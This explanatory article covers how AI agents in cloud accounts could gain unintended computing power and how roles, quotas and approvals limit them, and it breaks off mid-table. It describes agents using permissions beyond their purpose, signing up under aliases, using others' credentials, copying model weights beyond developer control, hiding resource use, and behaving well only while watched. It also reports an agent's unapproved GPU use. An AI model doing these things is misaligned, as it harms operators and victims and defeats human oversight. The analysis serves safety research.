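# AI agents in cloud infrastructure: how they could acquire computing power, and how that could be tracked or limited

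## Cloud compute and what an AI agent can do with it

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure own data centres and rent out the machines in them by the hour or even by the second. A person or a program sends the provider a request, and a computer starts up in a data centre that may be on another continent. AI companies rent a great deal of computing power ("compute") this way, mostly as graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips that train and run AI models.

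An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and holds the cloud account it uses. Cloud providers let customers manage machines through software, so an agent with the right credentials can start, resize and shut down machines just as an engineer's script would. Operators give agents this access because it saves work. But the same access could let an advanced system gain computing power that nobody meant it to have. Whether it could depends a good deal on how providers rent out their machines.

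### One request from start to finish

Suppose an operator asks an agent to test a web application, and the agent needs another machine to do it. The agent requests one from the provider's control plane, the part of the service that creates, changes and deletes resources. The machines that do the work belong to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies launching a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one) as a control-plane action, and reading and writing stored files as data-plane actions. An agent with access only to the files might damage them, but it could not launch a virtual machine.

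The provider then decides whether to comply. The request carries a credential, a key or token that proves who is calling, and AWS matches it to an identity that the account trusts. Often that identity is a role, which is a named set of permissions that a user, program or machine can take on. According to AWS's *How IAM works* (IAM stands for identity and access management), AWS denies a request unless a policy explicitly allows the action, and one explicit prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The main exception is the root user, the identity created with the account. AWS generally allows whatever the root user requests within the account, so an operator who gives an agent root credentials gives up most of this check.

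AWS decides whether to allow a request based on the action, the resource, the caller's identity and permissions, and details such as the network address and the time. It does not check the agent's purpose, so a role that may launch machines for testing may launch the same machines for anything else, unless the policy includes a condition that distinguishes the two uses.

A permitted request can still fail if it exceeds the account's quota, the cap on how much of a resource the account may use. For EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, AWS sets quotas region by region and counts them in virtual processors (vCPUs), so a quota of 256 allows 32 machines with eight each. New accounts start with low quotas. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the defaults for its European Sovereign Cloud as five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for machine families with GPUs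 or other AI accelerators. AWS raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, and a customer can request an increase from a web page or, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, from the command line. An agent with the right permission could therefore file the request itself, though AWS reviews all such requests.

If the request is within the quota, the control plane finds a physical host with spare capacity, connects the network, prepares storage, adds the firewall rules and starts the virtual machine.

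The new machine often needs permissions of its own, because the application on it may have to read a database or save files. The operator could copy a key onto it, but AWS recommends attaching a role instead. Programs on the machine then fetch temporary credentials for that role, as AWS describes in *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*. An agent that attaches a role can gain access it did not have before. Doing so requires a separate permission on AWS, and Google Cloud has a comparable check. AWS warns administrators to grant this permission with care. In its example, a user called Alice is not allowed to access stored files, but if she can attach a role that has access, the service she starts can reach them on her behalf. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same authorised request can return a machine with a narrow or a broad role,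 and that the record of the transaction can look identical either way.

AWS charges for a machine by the second, with a one-minute minimum, from when it starts running until someone stops it. AWS updates its budgeting tool only up to three times a day, typically every 8 to 12 hours, and cautions that spending can pass a customer's alert threshold before the alert goes out. An agent that starts expensive machines in the evening may therefore have finished with them before its operator learns what they cost.

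### How one instruction creates many machines

Engineers who run large services rarely start machines one at a time. Many describe what they want in a file and let a tool build it, a practice called infrastructure as code. One such tool is Terraform, made by the software company HashiCorp. According to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, the tool compares the file with what already exists, draws up a plan, and carries it out once someone approves it. The number of machines can be a single figure in the file. An example in HashiCorp's *count reference* sets this figure to four to create four nearly identical servers. Changing it to 400 would create four hundred with one approval, provided that the quota allowed it and the person approving the plan did not object to the number.

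With automatic scaling, nobody approves individual machines. The operator defines a group and sets its limits, and the provider's software adds machines when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The example group in AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?* has a minimum of four machines, a desired size of six and a maximum of twelve. The service also replaces machines that fail or that someone terminates, so if an administrator shuts down a suspicious machine without changing the group's settings, another will soon replace it. Any number of machines can share one role, so each new machine can have the same permissions as the rest.

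So the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much compute an agent controls. The group's maximum and the account's quota are better guides, but they are much less reliable if the agent is allowed to change either of them.

### Three routes to extra compute

There are three ways an agent could get compute that its operator did not intend it to have. It could use its permissions beyond their purpose, buy compute with money or accounts, or use someone else's compute.

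Going beyond the purpose of a permission is the hardest of these to notice. The operator authorised the agent to launch machines, but the agent launches them for some other purpose or leaves them running after the task is over. Every check in the walk-through above passes, and the provider sees an ordinary customer making ordinary requests. Zhu and Wang give a starker example, in which a task is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated machine with read-only access. The payment, amount and delivery are all in order, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. They prove that a monitor which looks only at the transaction cannot reliably catch this, because identical transaction records can correspond to very different powers. They propose quarantining each new resource until a separate check has established what it can do.

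An agent might also get compute outside the operator's cloud account, by opening an account with another provider and paying with a card or cryptocurrency, or by signing up for a free offer. Limits on the operator's own account do not apply there, and a spending cap gives only partial protection. In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, an agent that is allowed only one active helper signs up under four aliases and gets four helpers for free. In a third, the agent obtains a refund, but the credential it bought still works.

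An AI agent could use someone else's compute by running programs on a machine or in an account without the owner's consent. It might find a stranger's credential or break into a computer connected to the internet. The owner pays for the electricity or the cloud bill, and the first sign of trouble is likely to appear on the owner's side, where neither the agent's operator nor its developer is looking.

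The borders between these categories are not always clear. If an agent opens a new account with its operator's credit card without permission, it has misused the operator's money, but the case counts as buying because the provider sold the compute willingly. If it finds another customer's cloud key and starts machines with it, the case counts as using somebody else's compute, even though the provider may see only valid requests. The classification depends on how the agent got access to the machines, which also largely determines who could have stopped it: the operator through permissions, the seller through checks on new customers, or the victim through ordinary computer security.

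### What an agent might run on it

A rented machine can do very different jobs for an agent, and the differences matter more than the number of machines.

An agent most often uses cloud compute to run ordinary programs, such as a test suite, a website or a data analysis. Extra machines used this way let the agent finish sooner or do more at once. They can run up a large bill or do harm, depending on the program, but they don't make the model behind the agent more capable.

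The machine can also run the agent's own program while the model stays elsewhere. Many agents consist of two parts. A fairly small program keeps track of the task and operates the tools, and at each step it sends text over the internet to a model on a company's servers, which returns the next action. This program needs no special chips, so even the five standard vCPUs of a new account may be plenty. An agent could start dozens of copies of it, but they would all stop working if the company hosting the model closed the account. Developers do watch for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists monitoring user interactions among the available safeguards because it can help developers cut off malicious users, but adds that some forms of misuse are hard to detect.

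The machine could also hold a copy of the model's own weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's involvement. Of the three uses, only this one lets a system run independently of its developer's servers, so the developer can no longer see what the model is doing, refuse its requests or withdraw it. Safeguards also weaken, because anyone who holds the weights can modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard models with openly published weights.

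Getting a copy of those open-weight models only takes a download. The weights of most leading commercial models are on their developers' servers and would first have to be copied off them. Either way, the copy needs hardware to run on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several open-weight models in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. The smallest, from Alibaba, has 14 billion parameters (individual weights), and the largest, from Moonshot AI, has a trillion. At one byte per parameter, the small model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good GPU. The large one takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and has to be spread over several GPUs. A new AWS account with an accelerator quota of zero could not host the large model at any useful speed until AWS raised the quota.

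### When access becomes a problem

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or smuggling out model weights. But plenty of software has had such access for years without acquiring anything for itself. Unwanted acquisition happens only if the agent also has a reason to seek more compute and the ability to obtain and use it, and if the limits on the agent fail.

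An agent might take more machines without any hostile motive, simply to finish its task faster, and there is a general argument that capable agents with almost any goal would find resources useful. If an agent types 400 when it meant 4, the mistake costs its operator money and the same quota may well catch it, but it isn't evidence that the agent was seeking compute.

Huang and colleagues have tried to measure a similar combination for loss of control, in which an AI system durably operates beyond effective human control. That is a much larger problem than a few unauthorised servers, though having its own compute could help a system reach that point. They scored 13 leading models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so that a very low score on any one of them makes the total low. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84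 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases (1 would be a perfect match). A high correlation was likely, because the score includes capability and evasion, and the researchers counted a case as a failure only when the agent both completed the harmful objective and got past the monitor. The correlation for individual scenarios was weaker, at 0.57. Because the simulations supply the setting in which the agent acts, they also cannot show how much opportunity contributes. Huang and colleagues describe risk reports from Anthropic and from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, as organised around opportunity as well as means and motive.

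*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, states that there is growing evidence of AI capabilities that could undermine human control, but that these capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control. The agenda appeared in August 2026 but bases this judgement on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, so it doesn't account for the stronger models released since then. The judgement also concerns control as a whole, and an agent too weak to escape human control could still be able to keep a few GPUs running over a weekend.

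An AI system's reasons for acting and its abilities are hard to measure, and they change with every new model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore recommends that policymakers work on where people deploy the system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. In the cloud, people can already inspect and change these through roles, quotas and account checks. It is less certain how reliable these controls are, because most were designed for human customers and an agent may be looking for a way around them.

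## Why a capable agent might seek more compute

An agent could have a reason to gather compute even if its goal has nothing to do with computers, because compute is useful for many things. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) would find many of the same means useful, including resources. The argument began as informal reasoning about imaginary machines. Researchers have since proved parts of it for simplified agents, and philosophers have found gaps in it.

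### From chess robots to paperclips

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows that designers could remove it.

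In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more time, energy and matter, which would let it pursue chess more effectively. Because its goal covers only chess, harm to people doesn't count against a plan. Omohundro concludes that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will steal resources and try to break into other machines and copy itself.

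This argument assumes that the robot consistently chooses actions by their results, which Omohundro supports with a point from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, and other people can exploit such preferences for money. A system that can improve itself would therefore have a reason to get rid of them. But this only shows that its preferences would become consistent, and a robot could consistently prefer losing at chess to stealing a computer.

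The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines a convergent instrumental value as something that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so nobody should assume that a very intelligent system will limit what it takes.

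Bostrom applies this directly to compute. A superintelligence could use more of it to run faster and for longer, and could use other resources for backups and defences. An agent may keep seeking resources even if its goal has an obvious stopping point. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using extra resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but another check always has some value if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them.

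Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack a cheap way to do it, and may not be for agents with competitors of similar power. An agent in a rented cloud account is much more like these agents than like the superintelligence in his main example, because someone else owns the machines, charges for them and can take them back.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

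Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). These have a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy chooses an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

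Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best total the agent can achieve from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two.

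There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" also needs a precise definition. Shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way produces a set of versions of that function. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such set, at least as many versions support it as contradict it, so "most" may mean as little as half.

The main theorem compares sets of long-run outcomes, meaning patterns of states that the agent could go on visiting forever. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the other or with the remaining outcomes, then ending up in the larger set is best under most reward functions. The proof starts with any reward function that makes the smaller set best. Swapping the rewards of the smaller set's states with those of the copy inside the larger set gives a reward function that makes the larger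 set best. Different reward functions lead to different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions make the larger set best as make the smaller set best.

Shutdown is a clear case, because an agent that has shut down can reach no other outcome. In the video game Pac-Man, moving towards a ghost ends the game, while moving in other directions leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's actual score.

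The theorem doesn't extend to compute. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources, and they give an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because for most goals the agent can get what it needs more directly. Similarly, an agent that can finish its job on one machine may gain nothing by accepting an offer of ten.

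Another of their results is that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the two states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. Leaving aside the bill, if an agent can always launch another machine in one step and return it in one step, holding the machine adds at most 0.01 to its POWER when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. So an agent with dependable access to the cloud gains little from hoarding machines. It has more to gain if access is uncertain, for instance because its operator may revoke its role or the provider may run out of GPUs.

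The proofs also assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely and a policy that is exactly optimal. The main theorem applies only to average reward over unlimited time. The proofs give equal weight to every shuffled reward function, although designers usually try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

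### Putting a price on compute

Whether an agent benefits from acquiring more compute depends heavily on what the compute costs. Suppose an agent can bring about one of four outcomes, three of which require extra compute. The value of each outcome to the agent is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If compute is free, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3/4 chance that the agent does best by acquiring compute.

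Now let acquisition cost c, in the same units as the outcomes. The cost includes the price and any expected penalty. A price of 0.05 and a 40 percent chance of a penalty worth 0.5, for example, give c = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Call the best of the three compute-hungry outcomes m. Its probability density is 3m², and acquisition pays if m − c is more than the value of the free outcome, which happens with probability m − c whenever m is larger than c. Integrating 3m²(m − c) from c to 1 gives

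P = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The probability is about 0.50 at c = 0.25 and about 0.27 at c = 0.5. In the example, raising the chance of a penalty from 40 to 90 percent is enough to cause this drop.

The mix of outcomes matters as well, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

| Cost of acquisition | 1 of 4 outcomes needs compute | 3 of 4 need it | 99 of 100 need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
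| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

Even when 99 of 100 outcomes need compute, a cost of 0.5 brings the probability just below one half. Adding more such outcomes would hardly raise it, because no outcome can be worth more than 1 and the probability can never exceed 1 − c. The outcomes must also be distinct. If the three in the original example were three ways of running the same analysis and always had the same value, they would count as one, and the probability would start at 1/2 instead of 3/4.

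Some goals keep making more compute useful. An agent that values every additional digit of pi equally benefits from each additional machine, so a modest price wouldn't deter it for long. Most tasks people give agents in the cloud are finite, such as fixing a bug or running a test, so the value of more compute soon levels off. The tendency to seek more compute therefore depends on how the options are distributed and on what acquisition costs, and neither follows from the agent's intelligence.

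### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that because resources would be useful to an agent, the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

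He then tests the thesis with decision theory, imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are selected at random. He assumes that the expected strength of her desire is the same for every way the world could go, that the actual strength is as likely to be above that expectation as below it, and that knowing one of her desires reveals nothing about the others. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. The figure in the example above is higher, at 3/4, because that agent chooses among three outcomes after it gets the compute. If chance picked the outcome instead, the figure would fall to 1/2.

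Gallow finds the same effect in sequences of choices. In one example, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If her desires are random, she will very probably wait on the first day, since the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones. He concludes that Sia would be biased towards acts that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

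An action that leads to more choices later doesn't always bring more resources, as one of Gallow's examples shows. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices. This bias is different from an instinct for survival. Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, a person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

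One reply is that compute often gives an agent more choices later. A larger quota lets it run big jobs or small ones, today or next month, and costs nothing until it is used. In such cases, Gallow's result supports the prediction that the agent will acquire compute. The case for buying GPU time is less clear, because the agent spends money it could have used for something else. Gallow's argument is compatible with agents seeking compute, but it implies that predicting this requires looking at the decision they face.

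*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds that the thesis is partly true but limited in what it can predict. The paper argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings give only limited support to a claim about goals and situations in general. It finds the thesis more predictive when agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. A few extra GPUs would not bring an agent close to such power, so the thesis is least predictive for the small acquisitions that seem most likely in the near future.

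An agent with a motive to seek more compute might have only a weak one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about the people who live elsewhere. They make the comparison in a discussion of human extinction, but it applies to smaller harms too. An agent might value a second machine, but not enough to justify using a stolen key to get it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin identifies a different gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Philosophers disagree about what that account should be.

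### Trained models and random goals

Developers train AI models on human text and then on tasks, rewarding good performance, so a model trained to fix software seems more likely to end up with a tendency to fix software than with a random desire. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. It is probably the most important objection for anyone who wants to predict what existing agents will do.

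Turner came to share a version of this criticism. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post on the theorem, saying that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorem describes an agent that tries to maximise its reward function, whereas in actual training the algorithm uses reward to adjust the model, strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The resulting model need not care about reward at all, so a proof about policies that maximise reward perfectly may tell us little about the model that training produces.

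This doesn't invalidate the underlying mathematics. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) had already replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with a property it calls retargetability. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing some setting, such as which outcome it values, can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. If many more settings lead to the larger group than to the smaller one, most settings will produce power-seeking. The paper proves this for any decisions that depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and for a range of less perfect methods. Someone still has to show that a given language model makes decisions in one of these ways, and that its training didn't produce one of the exceptional settings.

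In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that many different goals would have led an agent to behave exactly as it did in training. They call these training-compatible goals and illustrate them with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

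Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The agent never visited the states ahead during training, so its training is compatible with goals that assign any rewards to them. If shutdown is best under one of these goals, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one option over the other favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least three quarters with three states and 99 percent with 99.

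The proof addresses the complaint that the earlier theorems ignored training, but it relies on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. It assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is selected at random from those compatible with its training, that the agent is patient, and that no state has a negative reward. Most importantly, it assumes that none of the states the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in its training. A cloud agent trained on thousands of command-line tasks will meet many familiar situations in its work, and its training can shape what it does in them. The proof also covers only shutdown. To extend it to compute, one would have to show that taking more machines lets the agent reach more states, as avoiding shutdown does, and then subtract the cost of taking them.

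Developers might be able to train the tendency away. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems won't share. He replies that the argument rests on power being useful for many objectives, not on a comparison with humans. He finds a different version of the objection stronger: it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways if people actively try, since human evolution involved no such effort. Carlsmith still expects such incentives to show up by default in systems that plan strategically and have problematic objectives. The two positions are compatible because training could still prevent what would otherwise happen by default.

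A model could, however, learn to behave well only while somebody is watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable model with broad, misaligned goals would act as its supervisors prefer for as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well, and after deployment it would seek power more directly. In the worked example, c is high during training because a penalty is likely, and it falls when the model detects that training is over. This prediction concerns systems that already have broad goals and can tell training from deployment, so it doesn't explain why a more ordinary agent would take extra machines.

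### A habit of gathering whatever helps

A more modest explanation doesn't assume that the agent has a lasting goal. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely in future. If extra compute helps an agent finish its tasks, and the reward depends only on whether it finishes them, training will make the agent more likely to get extra compute, even if it doesn't value compute or make any plans for it.

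Suppose an agent in training completes 60 percent of its tasks with one machine and 75 percent with four. If it earns 1 for a completed task and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 0.60 with one machine and 0.75 with four, so training favours using four. If its developers deduct 0.1 for each extra machine, the average reward with four falls to 0.45, and training favours using one. Developers who leave the cost of machines out of the reward may therefore train an agent to seek more compute without having thought about compute at all.

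This explanation fits existing agents better than a random goal does, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks. It may also account for some of the behaviour researchers have seen, such as when ROME, an agent from Alibaba, put GPUs to unapproved use during training. But the explanation is more limited. An agent that seeks compute only to finish a task has no reason to keep machines afterwards, although it may well leave them running if it was never rewarded for shutting them down. It also has little reason to protect its compute from its operator.

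An agent that has learned to get past obstacles to finish tasks could do damage, because it may treat a quota or a missing permission as one more obstacle. If developers penalize an agent only for the extra machines they notice, training rewards it equally for using fewer machines and for using machines that nobody notices. Even an agent without any long-term aim might therefore learn to conceal what it uses, provided that concealment was possible in its training environment and happened often enough to be reinforced.

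The explanations also call for different remedies. If an agent habitually seeks more compute because its reward left out the bill, including the bill should weaken the habit, and the developers can check this on similar tasks. An agent with a stable goal of its own might just wait until a penalty was less likely.

### What a measurement would have to separate

None of these arguments shows how often a particular language model would seek more compute. The proofs are based on counting goals, and nobody knows how likely training is to give a model each one. Huang and colleagues' combined score covers loss of control as a whole, so a model could score low on it and still rent more machines than it should.

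Experimenters could test this more directly by giving an agent a task it can finish on its current machine, offering it more compute at several prices, and counting how often it accepts. If the agent is weighing costs against benefits, it should accept less often as the price rises, roughly as in the table above. An agent acting from habit might accept at any price that was not included in its training. To find out whether the agent has a use for compute beyond the task, experimenters would have to let it keep running after it finishes and see whether it gives the machines back.

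The prompt can easily determine the result. If it tells a model to achieve its goal no matter what, the experimenters have supplied much of the motive, and a high rate of taking extra compute may mostly reflect obedience. Taking extra compute after an ordinary request would be better evidence of the model's own motive, and taking it despite an instruction to use only the machine it had would be stronger still. A low rate under that instruction would be useful to operators, who can put the same instruction in their own prompts. It would be weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test, because such a model might follow the instruction only when it expects somebody to check.

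## How AI tools run cloud infrastructure today

An agent's reasons for taking extra machines matter only if it can get them. Cloud providers now sell agents that can change infrastructure as well as describe it. AWS chief executive Matt Garman called agents "the super users of the cloud" in an interview with Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*. He had an interest in promoting new products for agents, but those products do give agents real access.

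Operators can give an AI tool one of three levels of autonomy. The tool can only recommend changes for a person to make, make changes after a person approves them, or make changes on its own within limits set in advance. Many products offer more than one of these levels, so knowing which product a company uses isn't enough to tell how much autonomy its agent has.

Automatic scaling also acts without human intervention, but it follows a fixed rule, whereas an agent diagnoses the problem and decides which of thousands of possible operations might fix it.

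### Amazon's operations agents

AWS FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses cloud bills, mostly makes recommendations. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, it reads cost data without approval, and the only external changes it can make are to tickets in Jira, a project tracker, and messages in Slack, a chat program. A user who requests a ticket in conversation has to confirm it, but scheduled automations file tickets without confirmation because the user authorised them in advance. The agent can't start or stop machines, though a person might do so on its advice, and AWS warns that its explanations of rising bills may be wrong.

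AWS DevOps Agent investigates outages and, since August 2026, can also make changes. The standard role that AWS creates for it is read-only. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes a test of the new write actions three days after their release. An administrator first has to register a role for these actions and then switch them on. Every change still needs a person's approval. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent's run pauses until the service receives a decision to approve or reject.

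The role can be very broad. AWS's ready-made policy for it, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action in the account except those of nine services that handle accounts, identities and credentials, where it allows only a few harmless lookups. The policy therefore lets an agent launch virtual machines and request higher quotas.

But the agent never works with all of these permissions at once. Takayama explains that each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources, and the operation can include only actions from a list that AWS maintains. In one test, the agent planned to restore a missing firewall rule. The role allowed this, but the action wasn't on the list, so the change failed. In another, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama clicked "Approve", and the application recovered.

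The agent refuses some operations even with approval. It won't delete resources, alter the limits on permissions, or do anything that attaches a role, such as launching a machine that has one. This last refusal blocks the route Alice had to the stored files in AWS's example. Whether the agent can launch a machine without a role depends on whether AWS includes that action in its list, but a person would see the request first in either case.

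### Microsoft's operations agent

Azure SRE Agent does a similar job on Microsoft's cloud, with far fewer restrictions (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). According to Microsoft, it can run almost any command an engineer could type into Azure's command-line tool, including commands that create resources, resize machines and grant roles. Only a few fixed bans and the permissions of the identity it uses limit what it can do. One ban covers deletion, and another covers every command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. The ban on deletion protects databases, but it also means the agent can create a machine that only a person can delete.

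Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, which Azure creates alongside it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent that needs to make a change asks an administrator to lend it their permissions for that one operation. A Privileged agent also gets roles that match the kinds of resources in the groups it manages, so an agent that manages virtual machines could probably create more of them.

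Even a Reader agent always receives a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings. Microsoft recommends granting this role across the whole subscription (the Azure account unit that holds the resources). The role is meant to let the agent handle an alert from start to finish, but it also covers some of the monitoring that might reveal an unexpected machine.

A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before acting. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft sets the agent as a whole to Review by default, but that setting applies only where a plan or task has none of its own. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous.

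Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production, the live systems that customers use. It also advises operators to start with Review for two to four weeks and to switch to Autonomous only for the kinds of change they consistently approve. An operator who accepts the default for a production incident plan therefore gets Autonomous, contrary to Microsoft's recommendation. A Reader agent can do only limited damage in this mode because it still has to ask for access before it can change infrastructure. A Privileged agent with the same plan can make any change its roles allow without asking.

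Microsoft also lets operators connect the agent to AWS and Google Cloud. Google Cloud connections start with read access. Switching one to write access doesn't add any permissions on Google's side, so Google's access controls still determine what the agent can change. Google's counterpart to these products, Gemini Cloud Assist, began as an assistant that investigates faults and recommends fixes.

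### Coding agents and connectors

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can also manage cloud machines, for example by writing infrastructure code that a tool such as Terraform carries out. If a colleague reviews the planned changes first, the agent has only made a recommendation. But an agent that can run the tool with working credentials and without review is acting alone, even though it seems only to edit a file.

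AWS has observed that coding agents without up-to-date guidance tend to use the command line instead of infrastructure-as-code tools, and that they write permission policies far broader than necessary. An agent could therefore give a new machine too much access by mistake.

The other way is through a connector, a program that presents a cloud provider's functions to a model as tools. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. The AWS MCP Server lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's credentials, so the agent can create anything the user can. When AWS (2025) announced the server's preview, it listed launching virtual machines as one of the uses. Google announced its own connectors in December 2025, including one that lets agents create and resize virtual machines.

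AWS says customers wanted agents to work without a separate permission system, but also wanted the option of stricter rules for them. AWS therefore reused its existing permissions and added a label to requests that pass through the connector. An administrator can use the label to write a policy that lets a person make changes but limits the connector to reading. Without such a policy, the agent has the same powers as its user. The label identifies the connector, not the agent, so an agent that has a command line with the same credentials can call AWS directly, and those requests look like the user's own.

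The coding agent, rather than the connector, usually asks the user for approval. In a demonstration by AWS, Claude Code asked permission even to search the documentation. But one of the connector's tools lets an agent write a short script that makes many AWS calls. The script runs in an isolated environment without network access, but it has the user's AWS permissions, so a user who approves it once may be allowing it to start forty new machines.

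Operators can also keep an agent away from live systems by running it in an isolated development account. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), Greenamyre, a product manager at AWS, explains why these accounts make safe sandboxes for autonomous agents. However, the agent can still use as much compute as the account's quota allows.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change or create | Approval by default | Whose permissions it uses |
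|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS FinOps Agent | Costs and recommendations | Tickets and messages only | For tickets requested in chat or on demand | Its operator's setup |
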